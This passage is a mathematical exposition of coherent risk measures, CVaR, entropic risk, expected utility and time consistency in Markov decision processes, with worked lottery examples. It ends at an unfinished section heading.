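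Delbaen's extra condition excludes such cases. If a bounded sequence of returns decreases to X, the values of those returns must decrease to φ(X). With this condition and bounded returns, φ is again the lowest mean over a closed convex set of ordinary distributions. Delbaen notes that if unbounded returns are allowed on a continuous space, no coherent measure can be finite for every return. Some returns must have the value −∞, like a risk that nobody would insure.

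### The envelopes of common measures

The envelope of the mean contains only the original distribution p, while the envelope of the worst case contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, including the one that puts all its probability on the worst outcome.

For CVaR, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give the envelope for returns as all q with

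q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α for every outcome ω

No outcome can become more than 1/α times as likely as it was originally. The lowest mean under this limit comes from giving each outcome its maximum probability, starting with the worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same calculation that splits the atom at the VaR. In the lottery at α = 0.75, the probability of the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.75 = 0.533, and the win gets the remaining 0.467.

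The mean minus c times the lower semideviation also has an explicit envelope. The average shortfall below the mean is the largest value of E[h · (E[X] − X)] over all functions h between 0 and 1, because the best h is 1 where X is below its mean and 0 where it is above. Substituting this into the measure and collecting the terms in X shows that the envelope consists of the distributions

q(ω) = p(ω) · (1 + c(h(ω) − E[h])), with 0 ≤ h(ω) ≤ 1

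These weights can't be negative if c is at most 1, which is why the measure is coherent in that range. With c = 2, the free ticket has a weight of 0.1 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −0.08 on winning, which explains its value of −0.8. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* uses a variant that squares the shortfalls, averages them and takes the square root. This variant is also coherent for c up to 1.

Entropic value-at-risk limits the total departure of q from p. Its envelope is a ball in relative entropy, the set of all q with KL(q‖p) ≤ log(1/α). In the lottery at α = 0.75, the largest loss probability in the ball is about 0.772.

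| Measure | Distributions in the envelope | Lottery: worst loss probability | Lottery: value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p only | 0.4 | 40 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | q at most p/α in every outcome | 0.533 | 20 |
| Mean minus lower semideviation, c = 1 | p · (1 + h − E[h]), with h between 0 and 1 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Entropic value-at-risk, α = 0.75 | relative entropy from p at most log(1/α) | 0.772 | −15.9 |
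| Worst case | all distributions on the possible outcomes | 1 | −50 |

One coherent measure is at least as cautious as another for every return exactly when its envelope contains the other's. For example, every q in the CVaR envelope is at most p/α everywhere, so log(q/p) is at most log(1/α), and so is its average under q, KL(q‖p). The CVaR envelope therefore lies inside the entropic ball, and entropic value-at-risk is never higher than CVaR at the same α.

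A bad measure can also be identified from its envelope. Delbaen calls a coherent measure relevant if it gives a negative value to every return that can lose and can never gain. Under the continuity condition, a measure is relevant exactly when its envelope contains a distribution that gives positive probability to every possible event. The best-guess measure, which looks at a single scenario, is not relevant because its envelope contains only the distribution that puts all its probability on that scenario.

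### Law-invariant measures and Kusuoka's theorem

Most measures in use are law-invariant, and their envelopes have more structure. Suppose there are N equally likely outcomes. Swapping the returns of two outcomes leaves the distribution of the return unchanged, so it must also leave φ unchanged. The envelope therefore contains every rearrangement of any list of probabilities it contains. Among the rearrangements, the lowest mean comes from giving the largest probability to the worst return, the next largest to the next worst, and so on. If x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_N are the sorted returns, then

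φ(X) = min over lists q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … ≥ q_N in U of q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + q_N x_N

Each of these weighted sums is a spectral measure and also a weighted average of CVaRs. The CVaR at level k/N is the average of the k worst returns, and its weight is k(q_k − q_{k+1}), with q_{N+1} = 0. For four outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights on the CVaRs at levels 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

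For a general distribution, the weights form a curve, the spectrum:

φ(X) = ∫₀¹ w(u) VaR_u(X) du

where w is never negative, never increases with u and has a total area of 1. Acerbi introduced these measures in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*. The spectrum of CVaR is 1/α up to the level α and 0 beyond it, so CVaR ignores all differences between returns in the better part of the distribution. A spectrum that falls steadily, such as w(u) = 2(1 − u), takes every quantile into account. Its value is the mean of the worse of two independent draws of X. In the lottery, both draws win with probability 0.36, so the value is 0.36 × 100 − 0.64 × 50 = 4.

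Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved the general result for probability spaces without atoms, where any event can be split into smaller ones. On these spaces, every law-invariant coherent measure that satisfies Delbaen's condition is the lowest value over a set of spectral measures. The set needs only one member exactly when the measure is comonotone additive, which explains why Majumdar and Pavone's axioms lead to the spectral class. Kusuoka also proved that CVaR is the highest law-invariant coherent measure that never exceeds VaR at the same level, so a regulator who wants a coherent replacement for VaR that is never more lenient can choose CVaR or something stricter.

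The mean minus c times the lower semideviation is coherent and law-invariant but not spectral. Its Kusuoka form is

min over κ between 0 and 1 of { (1 − cκ) · E[X] + cκ · CVaR_κ(X) }

For a fixed κ, the expression in brackets is a weighted average of the mean and a CVaR, so it is spectral. The minimum occurs when κ equals the probability that X falls below its mean. In the lottery that probability is 0.4, and with c = 1 the value is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−50) = 4.

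The theorem can fail if the probability space has atoms. In a space whose only two outcomes have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, two different returns never have the same distribution, so every measure is law-invariant. One such measure is the return in the outcome with probability 0.6, which gives the lottery a value of 100. An average of CVaRs cannot exceed the mean, which is 40, so this measure has no Kusuoka form. *Kusuoka Representations of Coherent Risk Measures in General Probability Spaces* (2013) avoids this problem by considering only measures that can be extended coherently to all finite distributions. For an MDP with finitely many outcomes, that means choosing a rule that would also make sense for other transition probabilities, as CVaR does.

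### Can tossing a coin reduce risk?

A coin toss between two policies mixes their probability distributions, so concavity in the return does not settle whether it helps. That depends on how φ responds to the probabilities. For CVaR, a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev gives the answer:

CVaR(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) · E[max(0, z − X)] }

The formula follows from the envelope. X is never below z − max(0, z − X), and no q in the envelope exceeds p/α, so the expression in brackets is at most E_q[X] for every such q. It equals the smallest E_q[X] when z is the VaR. In the lottery at α = 0.75, z = 100 gives 100 − 0.4 × 150/0.75 = 20.

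For a fixed z, the expression in brackets is linear in the probabilities, so its value for a fair coin toss between two policies is the average of its values for the two. The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima. CVaR is therefore convex in the distribution, and a coin toss cannot have a higher CVaR than the better of the two policies. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, make the same argument for costs, where the inequality reverses, and extend it to all coherent spectral measures.

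Other coherent measures can reward a coin toss. Consider two policies:

- Policy A returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 8 and its lower semideviation is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.
- Policy B returns 5 with probability 0.8 and 40 otherwise. Its mean is 12 and its lower semideviation is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6.

Under the mean minus the lower semideviation, both policies are worth 6.4. A fair coin toss between them has a mean of 10. It returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 5 with probability 0.4, so its lower semideviation is 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 and its value is 7. The toss is worth more because the measure now compares the returns of both policies with the same mean. Policy B's usual return of 5 is now 5 below the mean instead of 7, and policy A's usual return of 10 is not below it. Under CVaR at α = 0.5, policy A is worth 6, policy B 5 and the coin toss 4.

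The Kusuoka form gives another explanation. For any single κ, the value of the toss is no higher than the average of the two policies' values. But policy A's minimum is at κ = 0.2 and policy B's is at κ = 0.8, and the value of the toss must be computed with the same κ for both.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, find that under most common risk measures, randomising never improves on the best single decision when the probabilities are known. Measures based on the mean and a deviation or semideviation are exceptions, but even with these, randomising doesn't help if the measure is convex and the decision maker can choose any average of two permitted decisions. For example, a shopkeeper deciding between ordering 10 and 20 units can order 15, but a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right can't take the average of the two.

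In an MDP, a policy that tosses a new coin each time it visits a state is equivalent to a mixture of plans, some of which take different actions on different visits. If an agent's only alternative to randomising is one fixed action per state, it cannot follow any single plan that varies its action between visits, so it may gain from randomising even under CVaR.

Randomising is more useful when the probabilities themselves are uncertain, as in Gangwani and Sinha's two-scenario game. Delage and colleagues give a similar example, in which a player names a colour and then draws a ball from an urn with red and blue balls in unknown proportions. The player loses 1 if the colours match and wins 1 otherwise. The worst-case mean is −1 if the player simply names either colour, but 0 if the player chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin.

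They also consider a manager choosing one of five projects whose chances of success are uncertain, with a limit on the total error in the five estimated chances. The best single project has a worst-case mean of 0.50 million dollars. (By the paper's figures this is the safest project, although they write that the riskiest is best.) Choosing at random among the three riskiest, with probabilities of 47, 30 and 23 per cent, raises the worst-case mean to 1.48 million dollars. An error that would ruin one project matters less when the manager picks that project less than half the time.

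Both examples use the lowest mean over a set of distributions, which is a coherent measure. They are consistent with the result for CVaR because they average over the coin before taking the worst case, so the random choice acts as a blend. When CVaR applies to the final return, the coin is another source of bad luck, and the worst α fraction of returns can include those from its unlucky side.

### Does anyone have to believe the worst case?

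The envelope is mathematically a set of alternative models of the world, and φ evaluates each return under the least favourable one. Föllmer and Weber say that these models take "the role of stress tests". In some applications, the set represents real doubt about which model is correct. A planner who distrusts the estimated transition probabilities of an MDP can choose the envelope directly, as in robust MDPs. Maxmin expected utility is a similar economic model of choice under unknown probabilities.

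However, using a coherent measure does not require any doubt about p. Someone can know the odds of a roulette wheel exactly and still prefer to judge bets by CVaR. The reweighted distribution is then only a way to calculate an average over the bad outcomes, and often it would not be a credible model. For example, the bet that loses 950 with probability 0.01 has a CVaR of −150 at α = 0.05. That is the mean the bet would have if the loss had probability 0.2, which is twenty times its true probability.

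The worst distribution also depends on the return. In the lottery at α = 0.75, the worst distribution for the player gives the player's win a probability of 0.467, and the value is 20. The person on the other side of the bet wins 50 when the player loses and loses 100 when the player wins. For that position, the same measure raises the probability of the player's win to 0.8 and gives a value of −70. No single distribution produces both values, so replacing p with one more pessimistic distribution and maximising the mean is generally not the same as maximising a coherent measure. Learning algorithms that use the worst distribution to compute gradients therefore have to recompute it whenever the policy changes.

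We therefore cannot tell from the value of a return whether caution comes from dislike of losses or from doubt about the model. A gambler who knows that the lottery wins with probability 0.6 and uses CVaR at α = 0.75 values it at 20. So does a sceptic who thinks the probability is between 0.467 and 0.8 and uses the lowest mean in that range. Their valuations differ if the organiser publishes the results of a million past plays, of which 60 per cent were wins. The sceptic's range then shrinks to about 0.6 and their valuation rises to about 40, while the gambler, who already knew the probability, still values the lottery at 20.

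## How does a coherent measure differ from expected utility?

A coherent measure changes the probabilities of the outcomes and then averages the amounts. Expected utility, the older way of valuing gambles cautiously, keeps the probabilities and averages a utility u(X) that increases with the amount X. If u is concave, each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, so a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds.

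Utility has no natural unit, so economists convert the average back into money. The certainty equivalent of a return X is the sure amount that has the same utility:

CE(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

Suppose someone who owns 200 has logarithmic utility, u(w) = log w, where w is total wealth. The earlier lottery, which loses 50 or wins 100, would leave them with 150 or 300. The certainty equivalent of their final wealth is exp(0.4 log 150 + 0.6 log 300) ≈ 227, so the lottery is worth about 27 to them, compared with its mean of 40. Someone with the same utility function who owns 1,000 would value it at about 37.

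### The independence axiom

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences have this form. Their central condition, the independence axiom, requires that a person who prefers X to Y also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for any return Z and any probability p above 0. Anyone who satisfies this axiom, ranks all returns consistently and does not change preferences abruptly when probabilities change slightly maximises the expectation of some function u.

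Expected utility satisfies the independence axiom because the first mixture has the value p·E[u(X)] + (1 − p)·E[u(Z)], and the second has the same Z term. Coherent measures generally violate the axiom. Independence implies that a coin toss between two policies is never worse than both, but under CVaR the toss in the previous section was worth 4, while the policies were worth 6 and 5.

### Where the two theories meet

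Logarithmic utility is not translation invariant. When the person with 200 receives a further 800, the certainty equivalent of total wealth with the lottery rises from about 227 to 1,037, an increase of 810. To find the utility functions that do satisfy the axiom, consider a small risk with mean 0 and variance v, added to wealth x. Its certainty equivalent is approximately

x − ½ · a(x) · v, where a(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x)

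The function a is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of risk aversion. Translation invariance requires the same deduction at every level of wealth, so a(x) must be a constant β, which gives u″ = −βu′. Apart from changes of scale and origin, the increasing solutions are linear if β = 0 and exponential otherwise. For a cautious person, β > 0 and u(x) = −exp(−βx). Föllmer and Weber trace the general result, which does not need u to be smooth, to work by Bruno de Finetti in 1931.

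The certainty equivalent of exponential utility is the entropic measure introduced earlier:

φ_β(X) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)]

The entropic risk measure with parameter β falls from the mean towards the worst case as β increases from 0 to infinity. For small β, it is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, as *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) shows with a series expansion.

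Positive homogeneity excludes every β except 0. Since φ_β(λX) = λφ_{λβ}(X), homogeneity would require φ_{λβ}(X) to equal φ_β(X) for every λ > 0. As λ shrinks to 0, φ_{λβ}(X) approaches the mean, so φ_β(X) would have to be the mean as well. The mean is therefore the only coherent measure that is also a certainty equivalent. (Homogeneity without translation invariance allows others. Under logarithmic utility, doubling every possible level of wealth doubles the certainty equivalent.)

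Linear and exponential utility also appear in a result about computation. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies which summaries of the return dynamic programming can optimise exactly when the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting. Working backwards from the last step succeeds only if the ranking of actions stays the same after mixing in what happens in other states, which is the independence axiom, and after adding the reward already collected. Among continuous summaries, only the mean and exponential utility meet both conditions. Tracking the whole distribution of the return does not make exact optimisation possible for any others.

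### Raising the stakes

The entropic measure and CVaR change very differently as the lottery gets larger. The table compares one play, ten independent plays, and one play in which the player loses 500 or wins 1,000.

| Measure | One play | Ten independent plays | One play at ten times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 12.8 | 128 | −408 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 20 | 306 | 200 |

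At ten times the stakes, the entropic player would pay up to 408 to avoid a gamble with a mean of 400. The mean-variance approximation is good for the original lottery (40 − 0.005 × 5,400 = 13) but useless for the larger one, where it gives −2,300, far below the worst possible outcome.

If the player can choose the stakes, the entropic value is highest at about 0.73 times the original stakes and becomes negative above 1.56 times. CVaR is 20 at the original stakes and grows in proportion to them, so a player who uses it and likes the lottery at all wants to bet as much as a budget or some other constraint allows.

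The entropic behaviour suits a person whose resources stay the same while the stakes grow, but it can become extreme. With β = 0.01, a player refuses any fair coin toss that could lose 70, however large the prize, because ½ exp(0.7) is more than 1. That may be sensible for someone with savings of 70, but it makes little sense for a large company, which would need a much smaller β. A company that is ten times richer and uses β = 0.001 values the large lottery at 128, exactly ten times what the smaller player would pay for the small one.

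CVaR is better than expected utility for a rule that must cover institutions of many sizes, because α does not need to be adjusted for size. But CVaR does not account for whether a particular owner could survive the loss. In an MDP, one can fix this by modelling bankruptcy as a state where rewards stop.

The entropic measure and CVaR also treat repeated bets differently. The entropic measure is additive over independent returns, so anyone who uses it and refuses one play also refuses any number of independent plays. Under CVaR at α = 0.5, one play is worth −20 and ten are worth about 219, because wins and losses partly cancel. People who would turn down one such bet but accept a long series of them behave as CVaR prescribes, at least if they care only about the final total.

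### Theories that relax independence

Economists have developed several alternatives to expected utility, and coherent measures fit into two of them. The first is the dual theory of choice, which Menahem Yaari published in 1987. Expected utility transforms only the amounts, whereas the dual theory transforms only the probabilities. It replaces the probability p of the worst outcomes with g(p), where g rises from 0 to 1, and then averages the amounts. For CVaR, g(p) = min(p/α, 1). When g is concave, bad outcomes gain weight and the result is a spectral measure. Föllmer and Weber note that VaR comes from a g that is not concave.

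Yaari also kept a version of independence, but for mixing returns instead of probabilities. If X is better than Y, blending each with the same Z preserves the ranking, provided that all three returns rise and fall together. This corresponds to the comonotone additivity that Majumdar and Pavone require of risk measures for robots.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) concerns unknown probabilities. A person has a set U of possible distributions, called priors, and values X by the lowest expected utility:

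min over q in U of E_q[u(X)]

With a linear u, this is a coherent measure whose risk envelope is U. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when Z is a lottery whose known odds are the same in every scenario. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either. In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini proposed a weaker form of independence, which gives the convex measures with their penalties. Yaari's theory describes a gambler who knows the odds of the lottery and still uses CVaR, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's covers a sceptic who doubts the odds.

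These theories can be combined with a curved utility function, which represents a separate dislike of risk. *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk* extends de Finetti's question to this setting. For a person with several priors, requiring the certainty equivalent to be translation invariant leads to the "entropy coherent" measures, which take the lowest entropic value over a set of distributions.

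CVaR is also closer to expected utility than it first appears. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's survey covers the optimized certainty equivalent, introduced by Ben-Tal and Teboulle:

max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }

One can read η as an amount taken out of the return and spent today. The utility u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β gives the entropic measure, and u(t) = min(t, 0)/α gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, with the VaR as the best η. For a fixed η, this formula is an ordinary expected utility with a kink at η. CVaR violates the independence axiom because the best η, and therefore the kink, depends on the distribution of the return.

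### Is independence a requirement of reason?

In the main argument for independence, a coin decides whether a person gets Z or the option they chose, X or Y. If the coin gives them Z, their choice made no difference. Otherwise, they hold X or Y just as if there had been no coin. So Z seems to give them no reason to choose differently than they would without the coin. Someone who does choose differently can also end up with a plan they want to abandon once the coin has landed, which the next section examines.

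The best reply is that some goals concern the whole distribution of outcomes. A supervisor who limits a bank's average loss in its worst 5 per cent of outcomes cannot judge one scenario alone, because whether that scenario is among the worst 5 per cent depends on the losses in the others. This defence is good for a decision made once, but much weaker for someone who will choose again after learning which scenario has occurred.

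The best-known argument against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices:

- The first is between a sure 1 million and a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01.
- The second is between 1 million with probability 0.11 and 5 million with probability 0.10, with nothing otherwise.

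Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second. No utility function is consistent with both preferences, because the first requires 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) and the second requires the opposite inequality.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, replied by imagining 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, and tickets 1 to 11 offer the same alternatives in both choices. Savage had been drawn to the common answers, but concluded from this presentation that they were a mistake. On that view, Allais's example shows how people choose but gives little evidence of how they should.

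A measure that relaxes the independence axiom does not necessarily match the choices of Allais's respondents. CVaR ranks the option with a chance of 5 million higher in both choices if α is above 0.9025, and in neither if α is lower. A spectral measure can reproduce the common pattern, which is to take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second. One example is the expected value of the lowest of three independent draws. In the first choice, it is 1 million for the certain option and 0.974 million for the other. In the second, it is 0.0013 million for the chance of 1 million and 0.005 million for the chance of 5 million.

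### What discounting does to exponential utility

Without discounting, exponential utility is almost as convenient as the mean. A reward r already received cannot change which action is best, because it only multiplies the rest by a positive factor, as in exp(−β(r + X₁)) = exp(−βr) · exp(−βX₁). *Dynamic risk measures (2010)* also cites a theorem that the entropic measure with constant β is the only one of a broad class of convex measures that stays consistent over time.

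Discounting changes this. For a known reward r,

φ_β(r + γX₁) = r + γφ_{βγ}(X₁)

The entropic measure applies risk aversion βγ to the return from the next step onwards, and βγᵗ to the return from t steps onwards. Risk aversion falls because discounting makes later stakes smaller, and the entropic measure is closer to risk-neutral when stakes are small. Under CVaR, γ factors out and α stays the same.

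The Bellman equation therefore needs the current risk aversion as a second argument:

V(s, β) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) log E[exp(−βγ · V(S₁, βγ))] }

The best action in a state can depend on β, and therefore on time. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, give an example with γ = 0.95 and β = 1. Every second step, a player enters a lottery with a prize of 7 and chooses between paying 1 for an 80 per cent chance of winning, paying nothing for a 50 per cent chance, and receiving 1 with a 20 per cent chance. Under the best plan, the player takes the sure payment of 1 in the first four lotteries and pays for the 80 per cent chance in every later one. This plan has a value of about 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best policy that always makes the same choice.

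By the fifth lottery, the effective risk aversion has dropped from 1 to 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. If the player restarted the calculation then with β = 1, the sure payment would look best again, because the situation is the same as at the start. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost (2012)* describes this as a preference that changes only because time has passed.

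For exponential utility of the total return in a finite MDP, Bäuerle and colleagues prove that some optimal policy becomes stationary after finitely many steps, and that for β close enough to 0 one is stationary from the start. Another option is to apply the entropic measure with the same β at every step, as *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk (2026)* does, but this changes the objective. In an example by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, a player repeatedly chooses between a bold gamble (0 or 4 with equal probability) and a cautious one (1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 5). Under exponential utility of the total return, it is optimal to choose the cautious gamble once and the bold one at every later step, while under the step-by-step version the cautious one is always optimal.

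### A comparison on two control problems

Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, compared the two criteria on a heater that should keep a room between 20 and 21 °C and two connected stormwater tanks whose pump should prevent overflow into a combined sewer. For each setting, they computed an optimal policy and simulated it 10 million times.

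Optimising exponential utility took 2 minutes for the heater and 10 minutes for the tanks, whereas optimising CVaR took 25 minutes and 136 hours. CVaR needs an extra state variable for the cost accumulated so far, which made the grid of states 67 times larger for the heater and 491 times larger for the tanks. Smith and Chapman had not optimised their code, so the exact times matter less than the grid sizes.

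The parameter β was harder to use. A small increase in risk aversion could lower the variance of the cost in exchange for a higher mean, as the approximation predicts. For some starting temperatures and water levels, a further increase raised both. The optimisation may still have worked, since exponential utility gives great weight to the most extreme costs, and a policy can reduce those while making the mean and variance worse. But β is a poor way to trade the mean against the variance, and the range in which it works is not known in advance. CVaR gave a consistent trade-off between the VaR and the average excess beyond it.

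Smith and Chapman consider CVaR more appropriate for stormwater, because regulations there already refer to events such as the 100-year storm and the cost function measures a physical volume of water. They see exponential utility as a better match for subjective goals such as indoor comfort, where extreme outcomes are inconvenient but not dangerous. However, their heater results made them doubt that exponential utility controls the variance well enough in practice. They also judged that CVaR requires too much computation for larger stormwater systems.

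## Why can a plan that is best at the start be rejected later?

An agent who acts repeatedly must revalue the remaining return after each observation, and its valuations at different times can conflict. Suppose an agent uses CVaR at α = 0.75 and is about to toss a fair coin. On heads, it loses 100. On tails, it can decline to play and receive 0, or play the lottery from the earlier sections, which loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6.

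Before the toss, the agent compares two plans:

Decline after tails: (0.5 × (−100) + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75 = −66.7

Play after tails: (0.5 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−50) + 0.05 × 100) / 0.75 = −73.3

The agent therefore plans to decline. After the coin lands tails, the lottery on its own has a CVaR of 20 and declining is worth 0, so the agent now wants to play. Its preference changes even though it knew that it would face this choice only after tails, and the odds of the lottery are the same as before.

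### Where the reversal comes from

Before the toss, the worst 75 per cent of outcomes include all of heads, which has probability 0.5. The remaining 0.25 covers only the worst half of the outcomes under tails, so the agent in effect judges the lottery by its CVaR at α = 0.5, which is −20. After the coin lands tails, the agent applies α = 0.75 to the lottery alone and gets 20.

The effective risk level on tails therefore depends on what heads would have paid. If heads pays 200 instead, every tails outcome falls within the worst 75 per cent, and the agent judges the lottery by its mean.

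| Heads pays | Effective α on tails | Lottery at that α | Plan to decline | Plan to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.5 | −20 | −66.7 | −73.3 |
| 200 | 1 | 40 | 66.7 | 93.3 |
| no coin toss | 0.75 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The agent can also plan to play the lottery and then refuse it after tails. This happens when heads pays 200 and the lottery's prize is only 50, which gives the lottery a mean of 10 and a CVaR of −3.3 at α = 0.75.

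Such changes of mind can cost money. In the original example, an agent that foresees its own reversal would pay up to 6.7 before the toss to have the lottery taken away, and after tails it would pay up to 20 to get it back. Suppose someone charges 5 to take the lottery away and then, after tails, unexpectedly offers to return it for 15. The agent ends up with −105 on heads and −70 or 80 on tails. Planning to play from the start would have left it better off in every outcome.

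The agent's preferences in the same example violate the independence axiom. It prefers the lottery to a sure 0, but reverses that preference when each is mixed half and half with a sure −100. Any strict violation of independence leads to a reversal of plan when a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the common outcome or the choice. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, credit Mark Machina and others with showing that such preferences become inconsistent over time, at least if the agent does not update them suitably.

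### Time consistency

To state the problem generally, we need to value a return X at each time t. A conditional risk measure φₜ does this based on what the agent has observed by then. It obeys the usual axioms, with any amount known at time t treated as a constant. For example, φₜ(X + m) = φₜ(X) + m if m is the reward already collected. A dynamic risk measure is a sequence φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_T of such measures, where φ_T(X) = X because nothing is uncertain at the end.

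Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that, under monotonicity and translation invariance, the value in one situation depends only on what can still happen from there. Suppose X and Y are equal if a coin lands tails and differ by at most c if it lands heads, and let φ₁ be the value after the toss. Then X is at most Y plus an amount that is c on heads and 0 on tails. This amount is known once the coin has landed, so monotonicity and translation invariance give φ₁(X) ≤ φ₁(Y) on tails. Swapping X and Y gives the opposite inequality, so the two values are equal on tails.

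A dynamic measure is time consistent if a return that is valued at least as highly as another in every situation tomorrow is also valued at least as highly today:

if φₜ₊₁(X) ≥ φₜ₊₁(Y) in every situation, then φₜ(X) ≥ φₜ(Y)

This is equivalent to a recursion, in which today's value of a return equals today's value of tomorrow's value:

φₜ(X) = φₜ(φₜ₊₁(X))

The recursion implies time consistency because φₜ is monotone. For the converse, let Y = φₜ₊₁(X). Y is known tomorrow, so X and Y both have value Y tomorrow. Time consistency then requires them to have the same value today, which is the recursion. For the mean, the recursion is the step in deriving the Bellman equation that averages the conditional means.

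CVaR at a fixed α fails this test. Tomorrow's values for the plan to play are −100 on heads and 20 on tails. The CVaR of those two values is −60, but the CVaR of the plan's final return is −73.3.

Choosing a different φ₁ cannot fix this. If φ₁ values the lottery at 0 or more on tails, time consistency requires the plan to play to be at least as good as the plan to decline when heads pays −100, but the plan to play has a lower CVaR. If φ₁ values the lottery at 0 or less, the plan to play should be no better when heads pays 200, but it has a higher CVaR. Since φ₁ on tails cannot depend on what heads would have paid, no φ₁ works in both cases. *Dynamic risk measures* states more generally that no time-consistent sequence of convex measures with a mild continuity property can start from CVaR.

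The same survey describes time consistency for coherent measures in terms of their risk envelopes. The initial envelope must contain exactly the distributions formed by combining any permitted distribution for the first step with any permitted distributions for the later steps. CVaR at α = 0.75 allows tails a probability of up to 0.667 and, after tails, allows the loss in the lottery a probability of up to 0.533. Combining them gives "tails, then loss" a probability of 0.356, but the initial envelope limits it to 0.2/0.75 = 0.267, so CVaR fails this condition.

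CVaR fails even a weaker test, that a return certain to be acceptable tomorrow must be acceptable today. Two policies from an earlier section have CVaRs of 6 and 5 at α = 0.5, but a fair coin toss between them has a CVaR of 4. A supervisor who requires a CVaR of at least 5 would reject the toss today and accept either result tomorrow. When α is fixed, a return that is certain to fall short tomorrow also falls short today, because CVaR is convex in the distribution.

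### Which measures are time consistent?

Kupper and Schachermayer asked which dynamic measures can be time consistent if today's value, φ₀, is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the probability distribution of the final return. They assume monotonicity, translation invariance and φₜ(0) = 0. They also assume that φ₀ is relevant in Delbaen's sense, so that a return that can lose but never gain has a negative value, and that every step brings a new random draw from a continuous distribution, independent of the past.

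They prove that the measure must then be entropic, with the same β at every time:

φₜ(X) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX) | information at time t]

Here β can be any real number or infinity, where β = 0 gives the mean, β = ∞ gives the worst case, and negative values describe a risk-seeking agent. Only the mean and the worst case are coherent in this family, so CVaR, the other spectral measures and entropic value-at-risk are excluded. The entropic measure passes the test because exp(−βφ₁(X)) is the conditional mean of exp(−βX), and averaging conditional means gives the overall mean.

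The fresh randomness condition matters because law invariance rules out very little in a model with only a few outcomes, as the earlier two-outcome example showed. But the theorem applies to anyone who wants a single rule, such as "CVaR at 5 per cent", for all transition probabilities.

Kupper and Schachermayer's 2009 proof uses infinitely many time steps. They take a coin toss for a tiny amount, add the premium that makes its value 0, and repeat it to form a random walk with drift. Time consistency implies that the value of the stopped walk equals its starting point. With a suitable stopping rule, the stopped walk can have almost any distribution, and law invariance implies that every return with that distribution has the same value as the stopped walk.

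Beiglböck and colleagues published a proof in July 2026 that needs only two periods. It considers a lottery drawn in the second period, independently of the first. The lottery's value after the first period must be the same whatever has happened. Otherwise, there would be two equally likely events A and B, with the lottery worth more after A than after B. A return that gives the lottery after A and a fixed amount otherwise has the same distribution as one that gives the lottery after B and that same amount otherwise. Law invariance requires the two returns to have equal values today, but the recursion would give them different values.

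It follows that replacing each lottery by its value doesn't change today's value. For example, a coin toss between two lotteries is worth the same as a coin toss between their values. CVaR lacked this property when it gave −60 and −73.3. By a theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti, a measure with this property is either the worst case or the certainty equivalent of some utility function u. Translation invariance then leaves only linear and exponential u, as in the previous section. Hans Föllmer had proved a similar result for convex measures with an added continuity condition, but the new proof assumes neither convexity nor continuity.

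A time-consistent measure such as the worst case does not always prevent reversals. Before the toss, the plan to play and the plan to decline both have a worst outcome of −100, so they are equally good. After tails, the worst outcome is −50 for playing and 0 for declining, so an agent that happened to choose the plan to play would abandon it. Shapiro and Li attribute such cases to a lack of strict monotonicity, which requires the value to rise whenever a return improves in some outcomes and worsens in none.

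### Does it matter when the agent finds out?

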